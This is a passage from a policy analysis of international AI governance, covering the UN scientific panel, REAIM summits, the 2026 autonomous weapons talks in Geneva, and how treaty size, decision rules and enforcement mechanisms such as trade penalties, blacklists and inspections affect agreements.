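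A panel kept at a distance from governments can still be influenced by companies, donors and its host institution. Oweke notes that four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. They also criticise the report for presenting a smooth consensus when its mandate is to record disagreements, and for relying on evidence from developers after warning that developers often assess their own systems. The panel's secretariat sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda.

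Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this shows that industry or donors have captured the panel. Publishing the declarations, the donations and the points of disagreement would answer much of the criticism. The panel's reliance on developers is harder to fix, because developers hold the models and largely decide who may test them. This reliance matters most to states with little AI capability, which have no tests of their own to compare with the panel's findings.

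### Common ground in regional forums

Many governments have discussed AI for years outside the UN. *Pragmatic pluralism*, a Cambridge University study (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), examined 327 policy documents and press releases published from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 72 from APEC and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a large language model to label the themes in each document, then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes further and mapped the connections between them.

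All four forums prioritised the same ten themes, including digital transformation, education and skills, gender equality and climate policy. They often proposed different ways to reach a similar goal, which Turobov and colleagues call functional equivalence. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favoured supervised trials of new rules, ASEAN wanted safeguards in the systems that organisations deploy, and the G20 asked for more varied training data. The researchers conclude that countries can cooperate without adopting identical laws. They also found local knowledge that a narrow group could miss, such as the fact that ASEAN has 117 million informal workers, whom rules written for formal companies may not reach.

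The study counts what officials chose to mention. It did not measure whether any of the approaches reduced bias, so their aims are equivalent but their results may not be. Agreement is also easy to find on themes as broad as digital transformation. AI risks are among the 15 most-mentioned themes for the African Union and the G20, but not for APEC or ASEAN, which suggests less common ground on the subjects an agreement on frontier AI would cover.

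These forums are also less separate from the great powers than the study implies. Its figure of 62 percent of world GDP for a "global majority" is APEC's share, which includes the United States and China. Both countries belong to the G20 as well.

In 2019 the G20 welcomed AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, so its developing members accepted a text that came largely from a group of richer countries. This complicates the argument that states must help write a standard before they will adopt it. However, the principles were non-binding, and a state can welcome them without applying them.

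### Counting heads and weighing capability at the REAIM summits

The Global Dialogue and the scientific panel both leave out military AI. Governments have discussed it at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which produced a non-binding document. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that more than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first document in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 states endorsed the second, but China did not.

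At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the document by the close, and the United States and China were not among the 35. The total reached 40 later that month. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names.

The last column below applies the UN panel's recent computing shares to all three summits. The ranges allow for the 10 percent of computing held outside the United States and China. The Seoul range excludes China's share.

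| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China | Endorsers' share of computing power in the largest known AI clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | 90–100% |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | 75–85% |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the close, 45 later | No | No | At most 10% |

More states endorsed the outcome at Seoul than at The Hague, but together they had less AI capability. The ten states that added their endorsements after A Coruña raised its total by more than a quarter but must have added little computing power.

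Computing power is a crude measure of military AI, since most of it sits in commercial data centres. Spain's list includes three nuclear-armed states, France, Britain and Pakistan. It also includes Ukraine, which is fighting a war that involves new AI tools and AI-enabled weapons. An agreement among these countries could affect how armed forces use AI even if the two leaders stay out.

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports several reasons people at the summit gave for the low number of signatories. Some delegates and other attendees said tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. Yasmin Afina,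 a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The declaration's 20 principles covered matters such as clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing.

These reasons point to different remedies. If the text was too concrete, the organisers of a wide forum may have to make it less so to gain signatures. If governments were mainly worried about relations with Washington, the same text might attract more endorsements in a calmer year. The late endorsements give the second explanation some support, but at least 40 of the 85 countries present had still not endorsed the text. Weakening it further would also have a drawback, because it already omitted three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission, including a permanent dialogue.

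Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, note that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations to the summit in Spain than to the one in Seoul. They argue that middle powers should continue without worrying about how much the two countries take part, and use the summits to help armed forces adopt AI safely. This is good advice for training and testing, but it would do much less to restrain an arms race between the United States and China.

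### American and Chinese views of universal forums

The US government keeps its distance from these forums as a matter of stated policy. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China. He also told the summit that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. His government had agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing two months earlier, so his rejection of global rules left room for other kinds of cooperation.

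The United States has a reasonable case for keeping its role in the Global Dialogue small. American companies would bear much of the cost of a limit on frontier models. Most governments in a 193-member forum would bear almost none of it, and could vote for restrictions or technology transfers that they would never have to match. But the Global Dialogue cannot impose rules on anyone, so a small role doesn't spare Washington any obligation, and it reduces American influence over the "common understandings" of 2027. Participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum.

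China presents itself as the defender of universal governance, with the UN as the main channel. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that President Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July 2026, and that in Shenzhen he asked the United States to coordinate with China on AI security risks. He also urged APEC leaders to keep technology development open (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*).

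These positions also serve China's interests. Openness would help China because it faces American controls on advanced chips, and supporting a forum that makes no binding rules requires little of it. China declined to endorse the last two REAIM documents even though they were non-binding. It is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which speakers in the same discussion described as more about appearances than clear commitments. China's support still has value, since governments often keep promises that suit them. Stronger evidence of commitment would be Beijing accepting a real burden in a UN forum, for example by agreeing to report serious incidents at Chinese developers.

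### The claim of affected states

Some advocates of wide membership say that states deserve a voice because AI affects their people, whether or not their presence makes an agreement work better. The ITU argues that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in designing the rules. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that AI can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind", as UN News (2026) reports. On this view, a lack of capability strengthens a state's claim, because a government that can neither build its own systems nor test foreign ones has few other ways to protect its people.

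The argument leaves open how much say each state should have. A serious accident with a frontier model could affect almost any country. If that gave every country a veto, any one of 193 governments could stop the two that account for most of the danger from reducing it, leaving everyone exposed for longer. Governments also represent the people affected imperfectly, as the differing priorities in the Geneva consultation suggest.

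A right to be heard would satisfy much of these states' claim to a seat without the drawbacks of full membership. Two governments designing an incident channel could publish their definition of a serious incident, invite comments through the Global Dialogue and promise to warn any country that an accident might affect. Full membership is easier to justify when a state would have to carry out part of the agreement, for example by applying a testing standard or refusing to host a prohibited training run. That state should help write the obligation, because the other members cannot carry it out on its territory.

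## Estimating how long talks will take and who can block them

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how hard it is to reach agreement when every state can block it. But it exaggerates the effect of the number of states, and it needs several corrections before officials can use it as a forecast.

### The arithmetic of agreement

If all *n* states must accept a draft and each independently accepts it with probability *p*, the chance of agreement is *pⁿ*. The states also have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 two-way relationships, any of which can bring an unrelated quarrel into the talks. The table sets *p* at 0.95, so each state is very likely to agree.

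| Forum | States | Chance that all accept | Acceptance rate needed for an even chance | Two-way relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | 2 | 90% | 71% | 1 |
| G7 | 7 | 70% | 91% | 21 |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 8,128 |

At these odds, a forum of 128 states that considered one new draft a year would take about 700 years on average to accept one. Yet the Convention, which restricts weapons such as mines and booby traps, already has five protocols, and its expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus in September 2026.

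The model is too pessimistic partly because states do not decide independently. Many follow an ally or a regional group. If each of the 128 followed one of five leaders, who decided independently, the chance of agreement would rise to 77 percent. A good chair can also make the number of relationships matter less by giving each delegation one draft to respond to instead of 127 other delegations. In a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, said the group had worked from 2024 on a single "rolling text" that he had put together from states' proposals.

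The model is too optimistic when some states have already decided to object. Suppose that 126 states are certain to accept a draft and that the other two each have a one-in-five chance of accepting it. If those two decide independently, the chance of agreement is 4 percent, the same as if they negotiated alone. A smaller forum improves the odds only if it leaves out the objectors, and on AI these are often the states that the agreement needs.

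The two objectors' decisions may also depend on each other. If neither wants to be the only one holding out, they will tend to accept or refuse together, and the chance rises towards 20 percent. So it is worth finding out whether each likely objector would block the text alone.

The odds of agreement also depend on the draft. Negotiators usually revise the text until objections go away, which is why large forums reach consensus far more often than the calculated odds imply. An official has to estimate both whether the talks will end in agreement and how much of the text will survive.

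### What each decision rule produces

| Decision rule | Who can block | Likely text | Whom a treaty binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any participant | What the least willing participant will accept | States that ratify it, potentially including the least willing |
| Two-thirds majority | A group of more than one-third | What two-thirds will accept | States that ratify it, often without the outvoted ones |
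| Opt-in coalition | Nobody outside the coalition | What the founders want | States that join |

The strictest possible agreement can vary widely with how many states must accept it. Suppose five states are discussing limits on a weapon, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). Each will accept anything up to its maximum, and the five maximums are 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Under consensus, the strictest possible text is a 1. A simple majority of three could adopt a 6, though the other two would probably not ratify it. The two states with the highest maximums could agree on an 8 by themselves.

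Which of these achieves most depends on who has the weapons. If the aim is to reduce the total, a rough measure is the strictness of the text multiplied by the share of weapons it covers. The consensus text scores 1, since it covers all of them. The majority's text does better if the three states that accept it hold more than a sixth of the weapons. If the least willing state holds nine-tenths of them, the consensus text achieves more because it includes that state, even though it is weaker.

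A vote can therefore give a majority the text it wants without changing what the minority does. In 2025, 156 states backed a draft UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a ban. The Assembly called on the Convention's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations", but those parties still had to decide by consensus whether to negotiate.

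The example also shows the trade-off between breadth, the number of states in an agreement, and depth. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined depth in 1996 as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they argued that states wanting deep cooperation should start with the keenest members and admit others as their preferences move closer. States that admit everyone at the start and hope to deepen the agreement later have to win over the most reluctant members at each step.

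Starting small also helps the founders when decisions require consensus. If they agree on strict rules before admitting reluctant states, those states cannot veto the rules' adoption and must accept them to join, and any founder can block later attempts to weaken them. The European Union grew in roughly this way, from six founding members to 27, although it also deepened its rules as it grew.

This strategy works best when outsiders come to want the benefits that members get. It is harder to apply to restraint in AI, because outsiders benefit without joining and the states keenest on restraint are rarely the most capable. A small group with strict rules could wait a long time for the United States or China to join.

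### The autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing such weapons in 2014. In 2023 they told their expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what legal form the instrument would take (United Nations, 2025).

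The group then had ten days of formal meetings a year for three years. That schedule explains some of the slowness, since a decade at this pace contains only about 100 days of formal negotiation. The September 2026 report described the weapons it covered, affirmed that the laws of war applied to them, and called for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

Delegations gave up parts of the draft report to reach consensus. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on how to apply human control in practice. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation, based on three sources and documents, which found that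 American and Russian negotiators had removed several safeguards from the draft.

Support for a treaty grew nonetheless. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the Convention. The coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 during the Review Conference in November, though this looser count includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument, as Jurist explains. Even so, a two-thirds majority of the 128 parties would have been 86, so supporters might well have won a vote. Under consensus, the added support made little difference while the United States and Russia remained opposed.

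Russia blocked the agenda as soon as the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The dispute was about when observers could speak. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia's main target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time as an observer to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States, the other main opponent of a treaty, also objected to Russia's conditions. Delegates got around the block by continuing the talks informally.

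Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. A proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had majority support early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes what happened to the wording.

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce | What it would contain |
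|---|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | Negotiate | A binding protocol | New legal rules |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Mainly clarification of existing law |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | Still in dispute |
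| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate | An instrument of undecided legal force | "Prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate | An instrument of undecided legal force | No mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding.

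Russia argued that existing humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI. Its representative told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The US delegation argued more for taking time, and wanted experts to work out in more detail how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. It suggested more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, which it described as a confidence-building measure. In November it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

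The American request for technical work has some merit, because a rule on human control is of little use if armies cannot tell what it requires. But that does not explain why states could not do the work while negotiating a treaty. Both governments also had less to lose from delay than the treaty's supporters did, since they could keep developing the weapons in the meantime. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. In a forum that decides by consensus, states that mind failure less have more bargaining power. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

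Two EU diplomats told Politico that, like Russia and the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules. France wanted a text with binding and non-binding parts. Even if Moscow had dropped its objections, supporters of binding rules would still have had to win over several other military powers.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. The wording gives him some support, because the 2023 mandate was only for the elements of an instrument, while the new one is for the instrument itself.

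Critics answered that the same states could block a binding text again in 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an "empty agreement". Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would have to negotiate them in another forum, as some did over landmines in the 1990s. Several governments had warned against this at the preparatory meeting. India, which has reservations about new restrictions, and South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, argued that parallel talks would fragment the rules.

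Thöni is probably right that nothing stronger was available that night, but his critics have the better case about what happens next. The new mandate changed neither the rule nor the objectors' interests, which had prevented a treaty. Even if the talks succeed in 2028, a protocol would take years to enter into force. The Convention's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, was adopted in November 2003 and took effect almost three years later, in November 2006. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in late 2031, about 17 years after the talks began, and only for the states that accepted it.

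### Whether small groups are faster

The G7 moved much faster on AI. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI process during its presidency in May 2023, and by the end of October the seven governments had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework through which companies can publicly report how they manage the risks the code covers.

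Keeping leaders interested proved harder. The process produced an update to the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from Évian in June did not mention it, as Tanner and colleagues report. The G7 presidency rotates each year, and each host has its own priorities. Companies can keep reporting without a mention from the leaders, but a voluntary scheme depends heavily on political attention because governments cannot legally compel companies to take part.

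A network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, also formed quickly. Ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to work towards creating it, and the members first met in San Francisco that November. They could begin joint tests without a treaty because each institute already had its own staff and budget.

The lack of a treaty also made the network easy to redirect. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety" and reflected a narrower focus on the science of testing models. This may have helped the network survive a change of government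 in Washington, since officials who distrust talk of AI safety may still want reliable measurements. The American centre kept testing. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release.

Comparing either group with the autonomous weapons talks is a misleading way to judge how size affects the speed of agreement, because the G7 and the institutes were not trying to write binding limits on weapons. Large forums can also agree quickly on voluntary texts, as governments did at the first REAIM summit.

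The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a better guide to how long it takes to negotiate binding rules. The Council's members, joined by other countries including the United States, Canada and Japan, began work in 2022 and adopted the text in May 2024. That was fast for a treaty, but the text exempts activities that protect national security, so the negotiators avoided the subject that divided states in Geneva.

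Legal force and subject matter therefore seem to explain more of the difference in speed than the number of participants does. Small groups have a good record of producing voluntary codes within months. The G7 has not tried to negotiate a treaty on frontier models, so its record cannot show that seven states would reach one faster than 40. An official who needs binding limits should allow years with a group of any size, and use small groups to move quickly on measures that are useful without legal force, such as shared tests or a common incident report form.

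### Signs that a venue has stalled

Officials can judge whether a forum has stopped working better from the wording of drafts than from how long the talks have taken, because slow talks can still be productive. Negotiators put square brackets around words they have not agreed on, and early drafts are normally full of them. In Geneva, every operative part of the proposal was still in brackets on the Thursday evening, a day before the conference was due to end. When the main verb is still in dispute that late, negotiators will probably have to accept a much weaker one to reach agreement.

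Renewed mandates deserve the same close reading. If the new mandate has the same task, the same rule and no firmer end point, the parties have gained time without committing to anything more. At the preparatory meeting, Panama sensibly suggested cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if states merely repeated its old mandate. That would free diplomats for other work and make it harder to present the meetings as progress.

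Agenda disputes are more serious when they have little to do with the subject of the talks. On the Thursday and Friday before the Review Conference, two annual meetings under the Convention's protocols ended without adopting their agendas because of the same Russian demands about observers. Better drafting on mines or autonomous weapons could not have settled that dispute, which was about Ukraine. A very short meeting is weaker evidence that talks are blocked. The Convention's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks. But its president had taken the role on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and delegates still set the dates for the following year.

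The rank of delegates can show how much a government expects from a forum, as with the working-level American team at the Global Dialogue. But rank can mislead, because technical talks need specialists more than ministers. It is better to ask what the delegates have authority to accept. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. A chair who learns of such limits before the session may still have time to approach the capital directly, but by the last night the chair can only change the text.

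## Making commitments hold in groups of different sizes

A treaty can be legally binding and still give its members no way to act against a member that breaks it. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a party. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979, but it never became binding because the United States did not ratify it. Both governments still kept broadly within its limits until 1986, partly because each knew the other could build more missiles. Officials therefore need to consider what a state would lose by breaking a promise, as well as whether the promise is legally binding.

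### When two states can hold each other to a deal

Suppose two states promise to restrain a type of AI training. In each period, both receive *R* if both keep their promises and *P* if neither does. A state that cheats while the other keeps its promise receives *T*, where *T* > *R* > *P*. Each state keeps its promise until it sees the other cheat, then abandons it for good. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much one unit of payoff in the next period is worth now.

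- Keeping the deal is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*).
- Cheating is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*), because the cheat gains *T* once and then *P* in every later period.

Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the discount factor *δ* must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to hold. If nobody notices the cheating for *k* periods, the cheat collects *T* in each of them, and *δ*ᵏ must be at least 0.5.

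| Periods of cheating before the other state responds | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The discount factor reflects both a government's patience and its confidence that the deal will last. A government that expects AI leadership to be decided in the next two years will put little weight on what happens afterwards, so it will keep to the deal only if it believes its rival would quickly catch it cheating.

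Fast detection matters even more if the cheat can keep its gains. Suppose a prohibited training run takes three months and inspectors find it only when it ends. The cheat then has a finished model, which may leave it better off than if neither side had cooperated. If it receives 2 instead of 1 in each period after the deal collapses, the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation with a three-period detection delay rises from 0.79 to 0.87.

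A deal can still hold if monitors miss some violations. Their chance *q* of catching the cheat in each period must be at least (1 − *δ*)(*T* − *R*)/[*δ*(*R* − *P*)]. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the original payoffs, an 11 percent chance is enough. If *T* rises to 12, the monitors need a 50 percent chance, and if it rises above 21, even certain detection after one period will not deter cheating. Modest monitoring might therefore protect an agreement to share test results, but a limit on frontier training needs much better monitoring if a state thinks one secret run could give it a decisive lead.

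The threat to abandon the deal for good can also set off a race between two states that have both kept their word, if a monitor mistakes a permitted run for a forbidden one. They can reduce this danger by agreeing to consult before they retaliate, or to retaliate only for a limited time, but a milder penalty deters less.

### Why punishment gets harder in a larger group

In a group of two, the injured state knows who cheated and has strong reason to respond. In a group of ten, if one member carried out forbidden training and the other nine responded by doing the same, they would harm each other as well as the cheat. They could agree on a penalty that harms only the cheat, but each would prefer the others to impose it. Suppose a state loses 3 by imposing the penalty, and each of the nine gains 1 if the cheat complies again. One state acting alone could produce a total benefit of 9 but would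 have a net loss of 2, so it waits for another to act.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the legal responses to a serious breach depend on whether the treaty is bilateral or multilateral. If it is bilateral, the other party may suspend or end it. Expelling the offender from a multilateral treaty requires the unanimous agreement of the remaining parties, though a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, as it might in a disarmament treaty, any other party may suspend its own obligations. A limit on frontier training would probably fall under this last rule, so the easiest legal response to a breach would be for the other parties to stop observing the limit themselves.

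Large groups have tried to make commitments hold by arranging penalties in advance. They reserve benefits for members, restrict trade with outsiders, review each other's conduct or fund a permanent inspectorate.

### Trade restrictions and climate clubs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties, starting in 1990, to stop importing ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties, and later to stop exporting to them. A non-party was exempt if it showed that it met the treaty's standards. The restrictions shrank the market for companies in non-party countries, and governments rarely had to use them against a holdout. From 1990, a fund paid developing countries' added costs of complying. Every UN member had joined by 2009.

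Members later faced a compliance problem when emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 began to rise after 2012. Scientists reported the increase in 2018, and in 2019 they traced much of it to eastern China. China tightened enforcement and emissions fell, without the other parties cutting off trade. Discovery and publicity were enough, probably because the Chinese government had little to gain from the illegal production. But outsiders took several years to notice the increase, and a state that hid an AI training run for that long could have used the model and replaced it several times.

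In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tested how strong a trade penalty has to be to make climate commitments hold. His model divides the world into 15 regions. Club members keep their domestic carbon price at or above a common target and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

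Without a tariff, no club was stable, and regions acting alone set an average carbon price of about a tenth of the efficient level. A small tariff could sustain a large club if the target price was low. At a target price of $50 per ton, a tariff of 5 percent or more achieved over 90 percent of the possible gains, but at $100, even a 10 percent tariff could not sustain an effective club. The penalty therefore has to rise with the cost of membership. The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate against the tariff, which is unlikely to hold for the United States or China.

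In an AI club, access to chips is the most likely substitute for the tariff. A small state might agree to report incidents in return for that access, but a state with its own chip industry is unlikely to agree to stop training its best models.

### Blacklists and inspectors

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, works without a treaty. Its roughly 40 members set standards, and experts from other countries review how well each government applies them. The FATF puts governments with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list". Banks then check customers from listed countries more closely or stop serving them, so the penalty doesn't depend on each government deciding to act. A 2021 study by International Monetary Fund economists found that grey-listing reduced a country's capital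 inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) expected a central AI body to face a trade-off between broad membership and strict rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) partly avoids this trade-off because its founders wrote strict rules in a small group, then spread them through regional bodies to more than 200 jurisdictions. It is much weaker against its most powerful members. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States their lowest rating for identifying who really owns companies, but the FATF did not put the country on its grey list, which names countries under increased monitoring. A similar list for AI might make chip makers and cloud companies wary of a small country that hosted forbidden training, but it would do little to the United States or China.

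International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards depend on inspectors. Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks the records, seals containers, installs cameras and measures samples. It sets its inspection schedule by how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. For separated plutonium, the traditional goal is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within one month. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 because much of it was at undeclared sites. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

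The delay in the reciprocity condition includes the time taken to respond as well as the time taken to detect cheating, because a cheat continues to gain until somebody responds. An opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions only in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation. Any of the Council's five permanent members could have vetoed them. If an AI agreement relied on the same procedure, the United States and China could each block any penalty against themselves.

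### What the Council of Europe's convention enforces

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires its parties to make public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess and reduce risks, and if an AI system seriously affects people's rights, they must give those people the information and procedures to challenge it. For private companies, governments can either apply the convention's own obligations or take other suitable measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* records that the European Union will apply the obligations through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

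The convention's exemptions cover much of what an agreement on frontier AI would need to control. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model without breaching the convention.

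Parties to the convention must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. They settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. The convention has no court, inspectorate or penalties of its own, and parties cannot rely on reciprocity to enforce it instead. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that human rights violations are hard to punish by retaliation in kind because governments have no direct reciprocal benefit to withdraw. If one party let its police misuse facial recognition, another would gain nothing by doing the same to its own citizens.

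The convention was not yet in force at the end of June 2026. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, but only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed four ratifications, including at least three by member states. EU countries take part through the Union, so those three would probably have to come from member states outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

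Within the EU, the AI Act's fines make many of the convention's obligations enforceable. But the Act would exist without the convention, and the EU has already delayed part of the Act. The convention will add the most in countries that have to pass new laws to join.

### What trade agreements add

Many trade agreements have the enforcement procedure that the convention lacks. A government that suspects a breach can take its partner to a panel. If the partner loses and still does not comply, the government can withdraw trade benefits of similar value. The retaliation is bilateral, but the panel limits its size and reduces the risk of a trade war. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, argue that such agreements are the only workable way to harmonise AI rules while a global treaty remains improbable.

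So far the AI clauses are too weak for a panel to enforce. Kushe and Mugdha cite a World Trade Organization figure that only 2 percent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision by October 2025. *AI-Related Disciplines* (Li and Tanita, 2024) examined five agreements with such provisions, four of them involving Singapore. None defined AI, and the clauses were 150 to 350 words long. The clauses asked governments to "recognize the importance" of AI or to "endeavour" to cooperate, and a panel would struggle to find that a government had failed to do either.

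Rules on data are often stricter. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) gives 16 agreements an average score of 30 out of 75 for the prominence and strength of their provisions on data and computing. Rules that protect cross-border data flows, or stop governments from requiring companies to keep their computers in the country, were more often binding than the rest. But the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asia-Pacific trade agreement, has footnotes that let each government decide for itself whether an exception is necessary.

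The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore has a rule on data flows that Li and Tanita class as binding, but Khorana and Mahate class as mere recognition that data flows are useful. The difference has little effect on enforcement because, as Li and Tanita note, an annex excludes the rule from dispute settlement.

Non-binding provisions may still change behaviour. Sisto and van der Marel, in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, studied 537 AI-related provisions in 137 agreements, of which 40 percent were non-binding. In sectors that use a lot of AI, binding provisions were associated with about 13 percent more trade and non-binding ones with about 12 percent more. The study defines "AI-related" broadly, including customs duties, data protection and intellectual property. The result is plausible for common standards, since companies that want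 to trade gain from following them. It is weak evidence for a limit on training, which would require a developer to give up something valuable.

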